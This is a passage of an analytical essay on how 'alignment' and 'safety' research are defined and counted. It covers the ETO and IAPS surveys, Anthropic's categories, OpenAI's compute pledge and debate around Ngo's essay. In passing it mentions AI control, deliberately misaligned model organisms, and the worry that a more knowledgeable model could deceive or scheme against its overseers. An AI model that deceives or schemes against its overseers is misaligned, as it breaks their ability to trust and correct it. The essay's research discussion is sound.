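These exclusions would ordinarily rule out MIRI's 2014 agenda, even though it gave one of the first technical definitions of an aligned system. ETO is also less likely to include a paper that stresses benchmark gains. The OpenAI team that tested process supervision relied on such gains, so its paper might have had a better chance of being included if the team had written more about safety and less about results.

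ETO's analysts labelled articles by hand and revised the definition over several rounds. The staff then wrote simple rules that used keywords and other clues to guess which articles were about safety. They kept a rule only if it was right about at least 74% of the articles it flagged. They used the rules' guesses as labels to train a classifier, which then sorted every English-language AI article in ETO's collection.

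ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, or about 2% of all AI research. ETO calls its figures estimates and says the classifier sometimes flags articles wrongly. Because safety articles are so rare, even a low error rate can distort the total. Suppose 200 of 10,000 articles are about safety, and a classifier finds 180 of them but wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,800. Its total would be 278, including 98 articles, more than a third, that aren't about safety.

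The counts may also be sensitive to changes in ETO's data or methods. American organisations contributed to 30% of the 45,000 articles, or about 13,500. ETO's figures for 2019 to 2024, a period one year later, include only 11,829 American articles. The field was growing, so a fall in American research is unlikely to explain the lower count.

The newer list of the ten companies with the most safety articles includes Robert Bosch, the German engineering company, with 93, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. This makes sense under ETO's definition, since Bosch makes car and factory parts that must not fail. It would seem strange to someone who wanted to know who is working on loss of control.

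### What three companies published

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), a study from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, covers papers from January 2022 to July 2024 that were strongly associated with Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. To be included, a paper also had to be relevant to developing AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. The researchers judged relevance from the title and abstract, and read further if they were unsure.

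They found 80 papers and put each in the category that fitted best:

| Category | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% |
| Honest AI | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | 1% |
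| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 | 0% |

The largest category contains RLHF and its successors, and people disagree most about whether this work counts as safety research. Classifying it as capabilities research would remove 31 of the 80 papers and raise interpretability's share from 24% to 39%. Delaney and colleagues concede in a footnote that "there is no clear boundary between safety and capabilities research".

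*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) covers only technical research done before companies release a system. It would leave out research on how a chatbot affects people after its release, even if that research did a lot for safety.

Published papers are also an unrepresentative sample of companies' research. Delaney and colleagues note that a company may keep safety research private if it also makes models more capable, since competitors could use it. Their count may therefore understate dual-use research, even though human feedback is already the largest category.

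### Would two people sort the papers the same way?

The four rules below, applied as written, classify the same work differently. "Probably" marks verdicts where the rules leave room for judgement.

| Work | Riedel and Deibel | ETO | Arb Research | Delaney and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping self-driving cars from misreading road signs | Usually no | Yes | Probably no | Probably no |
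| A paper on treaties to limit AI | Yes, if concern about transformative AI prompted it | Probably no | No | No |
| A technical agenda for aligning superintelligence | Yes | No | Probably yes | Yes, if one of the three companies published it |
| Training a chatbot to follow instructions | Only if concern about transformative AI prompted it | Probably yes | Yes | Yes, if one of the three companies published it |

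Two people applying a clear rule should at least get the same answer, but none of the five surveys reports how often people sorting the same papers agreed. Delaney and colleagues checked their categories with a language model and changed some of them. Arb asked 10 friends to review its draft and about 50 specialists to look over their own areas. These checks can catch mistakes, but they don't measure how often people agree.

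A raw percentage would not be enough either. If two people each labelled a random 2% of papers as safety research, they would agree on 96% of papers by chance, because they would both reject nearly everything. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two people agreed on 98% of papers, κ would be about 0.49, roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

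### Anthropic's middle category

Anthropic has a scheme for its own research that makes room for the overlap. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company sorts its projects into three areas:

- *Capabilities* makes AI systems better at any sort of task, for example through more efficient language models or better reinforcement learning algorithms.
- *Alignment capabilities* develops ways to train systems to be more helpful, honest and harmless. RLHF belongs here, as does debate.
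- *Alignment science* tries to find out whether systems are really aligned and whether today's methods will work on more capable ones. It includes interpretability and much of the company's testing.

Anthropic compares the last two to a blue team that builds defences and a red team that looks for weaknesses in them. It says some of its work on honesty falls on the border between the two.

The company uses the scheme to argue that RLHF "really" was safety research. It says that its later alignment methods would have been impossible without RLHF, and that alignment methods which make models more valuable may encourage other developers to invest in safety. That is a reasonable argument for getting safety methods adopted, but it doesn't show that RLHF advanced safety more than capabilities. A method that makes models more valuable also gives companies a reason to build more of them.

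The middle category is still better than having only two labels. If a company published its headcount for each area, readers who disagreed about RLHF could each calculate the safety share with or without alignment capabilities.

Whether a project counts as capabilities or alignment capabilities research depends on its purpose. An engineer who makes reinforcement learning more stable is doing capabilities research if the aim is a generally better model, and alignment capabilities research if the aim is a more honest one, even though the code could be identical.

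Anthropic also says it generally doesn't publish its capabilities research, because it doesn't want to speed up progress. An estimate based on its publications would therefore overstate the share of its research that is safety work.

### OpenAI's fifth

In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to this alignment work, to be used over four years.

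Less than a year later, both leaders had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team of about 25. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power...* (Kahn, 2024), a Fortune article based on about half a dozen anonymous sources, reported that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down requests for more chips. Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Tech Brew later cited a New Yorker investigation that put the team's share at around 1–2%, on the oldest hardware.

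One of Kahn's sources said nobody had made clear how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little for three years and most of it in the fourth. The promise also covered only computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and AI companies were adding more all the time.

Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in the first year and that this doubled every year. Over four years it would have 100 + 200 + 400 + 800 = 1,500 units. Setting aside 20 of the original units each year would come to 80, or 5.3% of the total. Setting aside 5 each year would come to 20, or 1.3%. The promise, which most people would have remembered as "20% for safety", could be read either way.

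The purpose of the computing power changed too. In a 2024 letter to US senators, OpenAI said it was keeping its promise, which it said had always covered safety work across the company and not just one team. The original announcement partly supports this, because it said many teams would contribute. But it promised the computing power for "superintelligence alignment", and described OpenAI's work on the safety of current models like ChatGPT as additional. If any safety work counts, OpenAI could keep its promise partly with work it had to do anyway to release its products.

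The refused requests are good evidence that OpenAI gave the team less than its members expected. They are weaker evidence that OpenAI broke the literal promise, because the four years don't end until July 2027 and the announcement set no yearly minimum. A pledge that named the eligible projects, the unit of measurement and a yearly amount would have been much easier to check.

### What would a third of the budget buy?

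In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio and other researchers called on companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Whether a company meets that target depends on what it counts as safety work.

In a hypothetical laboratory of 100 researchers, 10 work on interpretability, 10 on evaluations of dangerous abilities, 30 on post-training and 50 on pretraining. A strict critic might count only interpretability as safety work, arguing that evaluations measure risk without reducing it. Counting both interpretability and evaluations roughly matches Anthropic's alignment science. Adding all of post-training is close to what Arb does.

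The laboratory could also measure its budget in computing power instead of staff. Suppose each pretraining researcher uses nine units and every other staff member uses one, for a total of 500 units.

| What counts as safety | Share of staff | Safety researchers to hire to reach a third | Share of computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 10% | 35 | 2% |
| Interpretability and evaluations | 20% | 20 | 4% |
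| Interpretability, evaluations and post-training | 50% | 0 | 10% |

The laboratory already exceeds the target for staff under the broadest definition of safety work, but would have to hire 35 more safety researchers to meet it under the narrowest. It could go from failing to passing by changing the definition, without anyone changing what they do, so it has a reason to prefer a broad one. Measured by computing power, it falls well short under every definition.

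A more careful classifier would split the post-training team. If 10 of its members train the model to be honest and to refuse dangerous requests, while 20 train it to write better code, the safety share becomes 30%. Whether the share reaches a third would then depend on how the classifier counts a few people whose work does both.

### What funders can ask instead

A funder can decide whether to pay for a project without settling whether it is safety or capabilities research. Delaney and colleagues suggest looking at what companies are likely to do without outside money. They consider three incentives: a better reputation, easier compliance with regulations and a more useful product. All three apply to RLHF to some degree, so a charity that paid for more of it might just save a company money.

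They identify three areas that companies had published little about and seemed unlikely to take up: safety by design, multi-agent safety and model organisms of misalignment. Safety by design means building systems that are safe from the start, for example with formal proofs. Multi-agent safety concerns risks from AI systems interacting with one another. Model organisms are models that researchers deliberately make deceptive or otherwise misaligned to test whether safety methods work on them.

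Suppose a grant would pay for ten years of one researcher's work. If companies would have done eight of those years' work anyway, the grant adds two years of research. In a neglected area where companies would have done only one, a grant of the same length adds nine, more than four times as much, whether or not the work is called safety research.

Delaney and colleagues recognise that this approach has limits. A neglected area may be neglected because it isn't promising, and some research may do harm as well as good, so funders still have to judge whether a project is likely to reduce risk. The guesses about companies can also go out of date quickly. The 2024 study found no company papers on controlling untrusted AI systems, but Arb's review a year later lists all three companies as working on it.

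Large funders pay for work that plainly lowers a capability. Arb lists Coefficient Giving (the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy) and the UK government's AI Security Institute among the funders of unlearning, which removes dangerous knowledge or abilities from a model. Coefficient Giving also paid for Arb's review, which is one of the main attempts to classify this research.

### Research that is neither

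Any estimate of safety research's share of the field also depends on what counts as the field. Most machine learning is what Ngo calls applications research, aimed at narrow tasks such as reading invoices, so a ratio that counts it all as capabilities research is misleading.

ETO's estimate that 2% of AI papers are about safety depends on which papers it counts. Suppose that of every 1,000 AI papers, 20 are about safety, 80 advance general capabilities and 900 are applications. Safety is 2% of all the papers but 20% of those that are not applications. Some of the safety papers may also be applications, since ETO counts work on the safety of narrow systems. If 15 of the 20 are about narrow systems, excluding them as well leaves 85 papers, of which 5, or about 6%, are about the safety of general systems.

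The same thing can happen inside a company. If the invented laboratory bought a firm with 100 researchers who adapt AI to tasks like reading invoices, the laboratory's safety share would fall from 20% to 10% under the middle definition, even though the balance between its safety and capabilities research would not change.

However, applications research also has an unclear boundary. Wei and colleagues reworded a set of datasets as instructions. Each dataset covered a narrow task, but training a large model on all of them made it better at unfamiliar tasks. Someone classifying the datasets one by one could have called nearly all of them applications research and missed a general advance in capabilities.

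## Is the word to blame, or the incentives of the people who use it?

Incentives explain more than the word does. Researchers with a careful definition of alignment joined the same projects as researchers without one. They defended those projects by predicting good consequences, and no definition of the word rules out such predictions. The loose word mainly made the projects easier to explain to recruits and funders. Ngo made the fullest case against the people and their reasoning in *What just happened?* (August 2026), which drew a long and often critical discussion on LessWrong.

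### Pragmatic alignment

Ngo argues that the distinction between alignment research and capabilities research "lost most of its meaning" because alignment researchers did so much to advance capabilities. He calls the people involved "pragmatic alignment". He says they justified their projects with arguments about consequences, or accepted such arguments from others, and were committed "to almost never calling out misuse of those arguments".

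In a reply to a commenter, he describes how the field broadened. He counts MIRI's theory and Christiano's early proposals as work aimed directly at the hard parts of the alignment problem. Christiano then worked on RLHF at OpenAI and presented it as preparation for that kind of work. Amodei argued in turn that bigger language models would help research like Christiano's, and in 2019 Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao that OpenAI wanted a model "strong enough that we can really have a meaningful conversation about human values". Once people accepted one step as alignment work, the next project only had to help with that step to count as alignment work too.

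A small change in a guess can reverse the verdict on a project at the end of such a chain. Suppose that a direct advance on the alignment problem does 3 units of good, that every project does 1 unit of harm by bringing dangerous AI closer, and that each step has the same chance of leading to the next.

| Project | Benefit if each step has a 50% chance | Benefit if each step has a 60% chance |
|---|---|---|
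| Works on the problem directly | 3 | 3 |
| Helps someone do that | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Helps someone give that help | 0.75 | 1.08 |

The last project does more harm than good if the chance is 50%, but slightly more good than harm if it is 60%. Nobody can estimate these chances to within ten percentage points, so people who already want to do the project can defend an estimate that supports it.

Few people challenged these arguments in public. Ngo blames fear of criticising the powerful and a strong habit of assuming good faith, and he includes himself. He once downvoted a forum post on this subject because he worried about alienating OpenAI, and he says that money, prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined the company. He faults Christiano, whom he considers the most influential alignment researcher at OpenAI, for not criticising the company publicly while working there,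 but says that he and most of their colleagues did no better.

One commenter compared differential progress to throwing things on a bonfire in the hope of making it burn less. Ngo replied that groups disagree about what the bonfire is. As he describes them, mainstream safety researchers think it is anyone who works on capabilities, while Anthropic's safety researchers think it is anyone who does so outside Anthropic. Campaigners for a pause also include people who are on good terms with the companies. This is a caricature, but people do tend to define harmful work in a way that excludes their own, and a better definition of capabilities research would not change that.

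### Events and motives

Ngo joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021, so he saw much of this himself. His account of events is mostly well supported. For example, alignment researchers helped build early chatbots at all three companies, and Hassabis has confirmed how much RLHF mattered. But Ngo inferred people's motives, and one of those inferences has held up poorly.

The essay originally criticised Amodei for being unwilling to withhold OpenAI's paper on scaling laws, and contrasted him with outsiders who had kept their ideas quiet. Commenters answered that OpenAI had withheld the paper for about six months, and one had heard from a well-placed source that Amodei opposed publishing it. Ngo replied that he had no inside information and had inferred Amodei's attitude because Amodei led the team and was the paper's senior author. He retracted the claim, though he suspected the source was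 too charitable to Amodei.

Another inference in the essay is doubtful. People at DeepMind used to argue that language models were a safer route to AGI than agents trained mainly by reinforcement learning. Alignment researchers at all three companies then applied reinforcement learning to language models, and Ngo takes this as significant evidence that the argument was insincere. But someone can fear an agent that learns everything by trial and error and still accept some reinforcement learning on top of a model that has learned from human writing. InstructGPT's training penalised the model for drifting too far from what it had learned by imitation. Marks, of Anthropic, still thinks that language models were the safer route.

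A commenter offered a more mundane explanation than rationalisation, which was that people disagreed about how the future would go. Someone who expects AI systems to do 90% of the work of alignment will worry less about making them more capable, because capable systems could repair the damage later. Someone who cares more about how good the future is if humanity survives than about the odds of survival may also accept more risk. Such people could have made every choice that Ngo criticises without deceiving themselves.

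Ngo says he can't show that an honest accounting would find more harm than good, because the accounting depends on guesses about what would have happened otherwise. He relies instead on how people argued, saying that they often appealed to an alternative history without specifying it and did not revise their views when events went against them. His main example is Christiano's retrospective on RLHF, which he says did not mention ChatGPT in its first version. The commenter he was answering agreed that rationalisation was probably common but thought the alignment community's work had still done more good than harm.

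Ngo is more confident about "pessimization", which means producing the opposite of one's stated goals. He thinks nobody should trust such people with great power. But his commenters noticed that whether the safety community pessimized depends on what it is compared with. Two of them agreed that alignment is probably no further behind capabilities than if the community had never existed, but that it might be further ahead if everyone in the community had refused to work on capabilities. "Pessimization" therefore has some of the same vagueness as "alignment".

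### What the field rewards

Even when no one is confused about terms, companies can discourage safety researchers from speaking. Someone who worked in DeepMind's communications and policy department from 2018 described its rules in a comment on *What just happened?* The department guided researchers who were asked about existential risk, by journalists or anyone else, to dismiss it as science-fiction alarmism, say that DeepMind's AI would be safe by design, and turn to its benefits for health and the climate. Changing this took months of internal lobbying. The commenter blames middle managers, not DeepMind's leaders, and says the rules eased as AI risk became a more respectable subject.

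Marks says he now publishes less of his work at Anthropic than he used to. Some of the unpublished work is routine, and some would reveal how the company trains its models. Some also makes models more valuable, and to publish that work he would have to argue with colleagues who care more about the commercial race or worry about helping competitors go faster. Delaney and colleagues had suspected that companies hold back dual-use research for this last reason.

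Researchers get little in return for holding back ideas that could make models more capable. Jan Kulveit works at ACS, a Prague research group that studies the alignment of complex systems. In early 2023 the group discussed how language models might do better with somewhere to think, as a person might with pen and paper, and how better software around the models could make them more useful. Reasoning models now have something like that space to think. ACS saw both ideas as easy ways to raise capability, so it wrote nothing about them and continued its theoretical work. In his reply to Ngo, Kulveit says "you get ~zero credit for steps not taken". ACS had trouble keeping staff and raising money, though its funding has improved in 2026. Kulveit thinks that if the group had pursued the ideas, it might have grown and its members might have become richer and better known.

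Kulveit also points to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher whom Ngo praises for his integrity. Kokotajlo left the company and warned the public about it, and people paid attention because he had worked there. If he had been more far-sighted and refused to join, he would have struggled to get noticed. Kulveit says the same partly applies to Ngo, who has agreed that readers should be more sceptical of him because his money and prestige came partly from OpenAI. Another commenter pointed out that criticising the field has also earned Ngo a good deal of respect.

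Kulveit thinks most people don't knowingly trade safety for money or status. Their beliefs shift until the rewarding job seems harmless or even helpful, and intelligent people just find cleverer justifications. He concludes that the field should change its incentives rather than rely on people to make sacrifices. Ngo answers that communities that give credit for restraint will achieve more in the long run, and that he is trying to influence a small group, not the whole field. Focusing on a small group may be realistic, but it leaves everyone else with the incentives Kulveit describes.

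Giving researchers credit for withholding dangerous ideas is difficult because, without proof, anyone can claim to have withheld one. A commenter suggested that researchers publish a hash of each dangerous idea, which is a short code computed from the text that describes it. The hash reveals nothing about the idea, but when someone else announces it, the first discoverer can release the text and anyone can check that it matches. Another reader had considered doing this but decided against it, because showing that an idea was good takes a lot of writing and perhaps experiments. A third thought that having an idea is only a small part of making it work.

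Funders' habits also shape research, even when its name is precise. "AI control" means ways of using AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm. According to one comment on Ngo's essay, Redwood Research took up control for reasons specific to its position, and junior researchers copied the topic without understanding those reasons. Small grants and training programmes had them building things by their third day, when six weeks of reading might have been more useful. The commenter thinks many of them partly wasted their time, even though their topic was fairly clearly defined.

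Researchers can face opposite incentives depending on whose opinion matters to them. When someone complained that the safety community respects researchers at AI companies more than independent theorists, Habryka replied that in his circle, a job at one of those companies damages a person's reputation.

### Speaking from the inside

Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported in September that Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, was returning to join the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company. The foundation also put him on its Safety and Security Committee, which governs safety practices across OpenAI. He observes meetings of the company's own board but has no vote.

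Christiano said he was joining because OpenAI could reduce the danger significantly if it rose to the occasion. He put the risk of a catastrophic and permanent loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. He also said the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

Ngo was disappointed. He wrote that ties to OpenAI had led safety researchers, including himself and Christiano, to behave with less integrity, and he took the appointment as a commitment not to speak honestly about AI companies. Christiano's statement counts against the strongest version of that claim, since he criticised the whole industry as he joined. But one reader supported Ngo's concern by pointing out that Christiano had signed OpenAI's standard non-disparagement agreement when he left in 2021. Christiano had not addressed this publicly before the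 reader asked. He then explained the circumstances at length, and the reader found the explanation reasonable.

However alignment is defined, a promise not to criticise an employer restricts what people can say. It also makes an expert's silence harder for outsiders to interpret.

### Who uses the research

In *Safety isn't safety without a social model* (2024), AI researcher Andrew Critch argues more generally that no technical field is certain to help humanity, including AI safety and alignment. Many technical researchers would like to find such a field so that they don't have to think about corporate ethics or international politics. But the effect of a result depends on who uses it and how, so Critch wants researchers to form an explicit picture of how others will apply their work.

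His argument bears on one of the main defences of commercially useful safety research, that companies will adopt it. Suppose a method halves the harm from any system that uses it but makes the system more expensive. If the companies that adopt it account for a tenth of all use, total harm falls by 5%. A weaker method that prevents only a fifth of the harm but improves the product might spread to every company. Total harm would then fall by 20%, four times as much, if people used AI no more than before. If the improvement led them to use it 25% more, total harm would not change, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. A researcher who studied only the method could not tell which of these would happen.

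Raemon, a regular contributor to LessWrong, takes the argument further in the comments on *What just happened?* Companies already want to fix problems they and their customers can see. If safety researchers fix such a problem early, the product comes out sooner, and the less visible problems get no more attention than before. For instance, if a fault would have delayed a model by a year and outside researchers fix it in six months, the company can start on its next model six months early. Researchers working on problems that no customer has noticed then have six months less to solve them. Raemon thinks commercially useful safety work is "probably worse than useless" unless there is a specific reason to expect otherwise.

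Another commenter replied that this fails to distinguish visible problems that delay a release from those that don't. A company may assign some people to a problem without being willing to delay a release to solve it. Outside help with such a problem would make the product safer without bringing its release forward much. The reply seems right, but it also gives outside researchers a reason to avoid problems that are delaying a release, which may be the ones companies most want help with.

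This is the basis of a wider worry that research outside the companies drifts towards what companies need to ship products. Outside researchers want their methods used, and the companies have the models to use them on, as well as the best-paid jobs. Ngo's main example comes from inside OpenAI, where an early safety task was to stop people using GPT-2 to write pornography. The work grew into monitoring and safeguards for all of the company's products, and most of its alignment researchers saw this as a step towards safeguards against catastrophe. Ngo calls the area "product safety" or, less kindly, "brand safety", and he objects to some of it as political censorship. A commenter suggested that blocking pornography was a natural way to practise for blocking advice on biological weapons. If so, the company's need to protect its reputation led to useful work, although that need also determined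 what was done first.

Some evidence does suggest that researchers neglect the long-term problem. *PSA*, a post on LessWrong, says that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent AI. The exceptions it lists are the Alignment Research Center (which Christiano founded), a new organisation called Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind, and scattered individuals. Most other people in AI safety do work such as testing capabilities, assessing risks, working on policy or producing demonstrations.

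But companies' needs can't fully explain that pattern, because policy work and demonstrations of danger don't help anyone ship a product. A critic also disputed the count because it includes the Alignment Research Center's speculative attempt to explain neural networks but leaves out people who build on today's interpretability methods. It also leaves out people who make commercial models more honest and learn about oversight by doing so, even if they don't publish it.

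### The case for staying close to products

Marks thinks progress on alignment will inevitably help companies sell AI, since many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults. A model that ignores instructions or cheats on a task annoys customers now and could be dangerous later. In his reply to Ngo, he argues that a commercial benefit is therefore far from enough to condemn a piece of research. He adds that companies still compete mainly on how intelligent their models are, and only secondarily on alignment.

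He also thinks that avoiding capabilities questions makes for bad science. Alignment researchers will keep running into these questions because, in his view, there is no real division between alignment and capabilities. Researchers who avoid them may misunderstand their own results, and those who pursue them in secret slow everyone else down.

Working on commercial models also has practical advantages. Safety researchers can spot simple improvements, such as making training tasks harder to cheat on. They learn how training on one thing changes a model's behaviour elsewhere and how to put a new safety method into use quickly. Access to capable models matters more for some questions than others. Højmark and colleagues could compare early and late versions of o3 only because somebody had trained it.

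Marks concedes that a company can often give this product-related alignment work to staff with no particular interest in safety, so a safety researcher who does it adds little. He thinks speeding up a favourite AI company is very unlikely to be the best way to improve the world, and he recommends working at organisations such as METR and Redwood Research, or on safety teams inside the companies, over that. He and Ngo disagree less about career advice than about the past.

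Irving has described the same trade-off from experience. Explaining why he left Google DeepMind for the UK's AI Security Institute, he said that technical safety work in companies "both improves safety and speeds up the overall rate of progress on AI". He had hoped the safety benefits would outweigh the speedup, and he still thinks the arguments for this are correct in many cases. But in a passage that Ngo quotes, he said he found them "uneasy to live in day to day".

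### Would a sharper word have changed anything?

Christiano's career suggests that a precise definition would have changed little. He published his definition of intent alignment in 2018, while working on RLHF at OpenAI. The definition covers what it means for a system to be aligned, but his case for RLHF was about whether to build a stronger chatbot to learn how to align later systems. Leike also distinguished carefully between a model that can't do a task and one that can but doesn't. He still helped develop InstructGPT and later advocated automated alignment research.

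People who agreed about the goal also disagreed about the means. According to Ngo, Christiano opposed Amodei's plan to scale up OpenAI's language models, while Irving supported it. All three wanted AI systems to do what people want, but they disagreed about whether stronger models would help achieve that. A clearer definition of "alignment" could not have settled this question of strategy.

Some people also speed up AI openly. Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, then wrote *Situational Awareness*, an essay urging the United States to increase its lead in AI. He later started an investment fund with the same name. Ngo counts the fund's leaders as safety people whose reasoning went wrong. A commenter objected that Aschenbrenner had said what he wanted and was doing it. Ngo replied that Aschenbrenner had persuaded himself that the race was coming anyway, so he might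 as well make it a little safer. Whoever is right, Aschenbrenner could argue for the race without calling it alignment research.

A more precise word would have helped most with claims that escaped scrutiny because "alignment" was vague. WebGPT's supporters, for example, said that browsing would make models more honest. But a model is honest if it says what it believes, and a search engine mainly corrects false beliefs. If everyone had used "alignment" to mean intent alignment, a recruit could have seen that WebGPT mostly dealt with ignorance, which Christiano's definition deliberately leaves out. The broad word let people with different aims support the same project, much as Kirk and colleagues said an empty signifier does.

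The narrower word might have put off some of the researchers who joined WebGPT for alignment reasons. It probably would not have stopped the project, because OpenAI went ahead despite an internal objection to the safety case. Supporters could also have argued instead that browsing would help people check a model's answers. That is a better argument, since people can look up the sources a model cites, but it is about oversight, and supporters would have had to show that the project was improving oversight.

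## Is there a better way to sort the research?

Sorting research by its method is the most practical alternative to asking whether it is "alignment". A reader can usually tell from a paper what the researchers did, without guessing their motives or predicting the work's effects. But the method doesn't show whether the work reduces risk, and no proposal so far clearly classifies every disputed case.

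Five kinds of work make a good test. RLHF trains models on people's judgements of whole answers, and process supervision trains them on people's judgements of single steps. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how the parts of a neural network produce its behaviour. Work on adversarial robustness aims to make models withstand inputs designed to make them fail, such as jailbreaks. Evaluations of dangerous capabilities check whether a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon.

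### More specific names

The mildest proposal is to keep the word and always say which alignment it refers to. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, argue that anyone who uses the term should say what they want to align and what they want to align it with. They describe three ideals that answer these questions differently:

| Ideal | What researchers want to align | With what |
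|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | A model's measurable behaviour | Its developers' intentions |
| Social judiciousness | AI systems as people use them in society | An outside moral or social standard |
| Takeover avoidance | Whatever a future superhuman system is optimising for | Aims that don't lead it to take over |

They class OpenAI's InstructGPT work as task reliability. Under that ideal, they say, aligning a system just means making it better at its tasks. Using the more specific name therefore helps readers sort the research in a way that using "alignment" does not, because work aimed at task reliability is aimed at capability.

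The ideals can also conflict. Someone who worries about misinformation will want models to make fewer things up, but research toward that goal may draw objections from people who worry about takeover, because a model that understands the facts better, including facts about its own situation, could deceive its overseers more effectively. Jha and colleagues accept that some work largely avoids such conflicts, such as filtering training data, which may help against both takeover and social harms with little loss of task reliability. They argue from examples, though, and leave it to later experiments to find out how often training against false statements also makes a model better at scheming, so nobody knows yet whether such conflicts are common.

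The most useful suggestion from Jha and colleagues is to label experiments on today's models by what they test. Researchers who fear an AI takeover have no superhuman system to study, so they test something else, such as whether a current model has acceptable preferences. Jha and colleagues would call that "preference alignment". With that label, a critic could dispute the experiment without disputing the danger of takeover, and a supporter could ask how much the experiment reveals about that danger.

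Other people would use different terms. "AI existential safety" covers any work meant to prevent AI from causing extinction or a comparable catastrophe. A commenter on *AI alignment shouldn't be conflated with AI moral...* uses "AI x-safety" more broadly, for the whole project of making the arrival of advanced AI go well, but is open to a better term. Another suggestion is to split alignment into "aimability", being able to point an AI system at a chosen goal, and "goalcraft", choosing a good goal. This separates an engineering problem from an ethical one, but it doesn't separate safety from capabilities, because a company that can aim its models more accurately has a better product.

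"Capabilities" also needs a careful definition. A reply to *Alignment and capabilities* points out that if the word covers anything that makes AI more useful to a person or company, then alignment research is a very small part of capabilities research. Renaming alignment couldn't remove this overlap, because it comes from the definition of "capabilities".

### The researcher's goal

A reader commenting on *Defining alignment research* proposed sorting research by what the researcher is mainly trying to do. Under this rule, people who want to find out how to make AI systems aligned are doing alignment research, and people who want to make them more capable are doing capabilities research. Riedel and Deibel had used a similar rule for their bibliography. The reader thought motives were easier to judge than long-term effects because people usually state their motives, and researchers can at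 least judge their own.

Ngo answered with counterexamples. Someone who only wants to know how neural networks work is not mainly trying to align anything, even if the results help alignment a lot. Someone who trains one of the world's most capable models to study its alignment would count as an alignment researcher, and Ngo would bet that some of the people scaling up Anthropic's models see their work that way. He also brought up Chris Olah, who led Anthropic's early work on mechanistic interpretability. A person could read all of Olah's interpretability papers and still not know whether he was an alignment researcher. Ngo has talked to Olah and is sure he cares about alignment, but can't say how much of Olah's motivation is curiosity.

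The reader replied that work done purely out of curiosity is basic science and belongs in neither category. The definition was meant as advice to researchers choosing what to work on. The reader agreed that grant-makers should judge whether a proposal looks useful for alignment and ignore the applicant's intentions. This is sensible, but it means not using the definition for funding decisions, where people most need one.

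Ngo feared that if grants depended on motives, they would go to people who knew the right things to say. He also thinks that great discoveries have mostly come from people fascinated by their subject, and would rather an interpretability team hired someone like that than someone who cares about AI risk but finds neural networks dull. Another reader preferred the person who cares about AI risk and cited Marks's work on practical uses of interpretability, but noted that it builds on research by people who had no such use in mind. Knowing people's motives may help an employer predict what they will work on next, but it is little help in judging a finished paper.

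### The effect on each risk

thomasw, in *thomasw's shortform*, would drop the question of whether OpenAI's alignment research is "real alignment". Two others would replace it: how likely is the work to reduce existential risk, and do outside incentives already reward it enough? The first has to count any chance that the work brings dangerous AI closer. The second does not rule out everything profitable, because the market can reward something and still reward it too little.

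Effective altruists usually choose causes by how large a problem is, how easy it is to make progress on and how few people work on it. thomasw thinks the two questions improve on that list because they include the harm a project might do. They also don't push people towards work merely because nobody else is doing it.

It helps to ask the first question about each risk separately. Suppose a method cuts the risk of catastrophic misuse by a fifth but raises the risk of takeover by a twentieth. Two people can accept both figures and still disagree about the method:

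| | Believes misuse is a 5% risk and takeover 5% | Believes misuse is a 1% risk and takeover 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Change in misuse risk | −1 point | −0.2 points |
| Change in takeover risk | +0.25 points | +1.5 points |
| Total | −0.75 points | +1.3 points |

With a single safety label, researchers would argue about whether the method counted as safety research. Separate estimates show that they disagree about the world, even though they agree about the method.

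The estimates are hard to make well. In *What just happened?*, Ngo compares people who argue about marginal effects to an investor who believes the whole market is a bubble but promises to sell just before it bursts. In both cases, success depends on what many other people decide, and their decisions and one's own affect each other. He trusts almost no one in the field, including himself, to reason well about this. His warning is fair, but funders still have to choose what to fund, even if they refuse to make forecasts.

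Marks suggests a simpler check in the comments on the same essay. He asks whether it would be good for every AI developer to know about his work. If so, he probably wasn't doing it mainly to help Anthropic win. This is a good test for favouritism, but not for whether the work advances capabilities, because someone who thought faster progress was harmless would also be happy for every developer to have a better training algorithm.

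### Measured separation from capability

Ren and colleagues wanted safety research to pursue goals that experiments can separate from general capability. They checked for this separation by measuring how closely safety scores correlated with capability scores. Researchers can use such a measurement to end an argument about the purpose of a piece of work, and a company cannot improve its result by describing its work differently.

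However, the number describes a benchmark and a group of models, not a piece of research. To judge a method, researchers would need to train one model with it and one without it, then report the difference in both kinds of score, much as Ouyang and colleagues did for RLHF.

Even this method would only sort research that changes a model. It couldn't sort an interpretability tool, which has no honesty or mathematics score of its own.

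### Sorting by method

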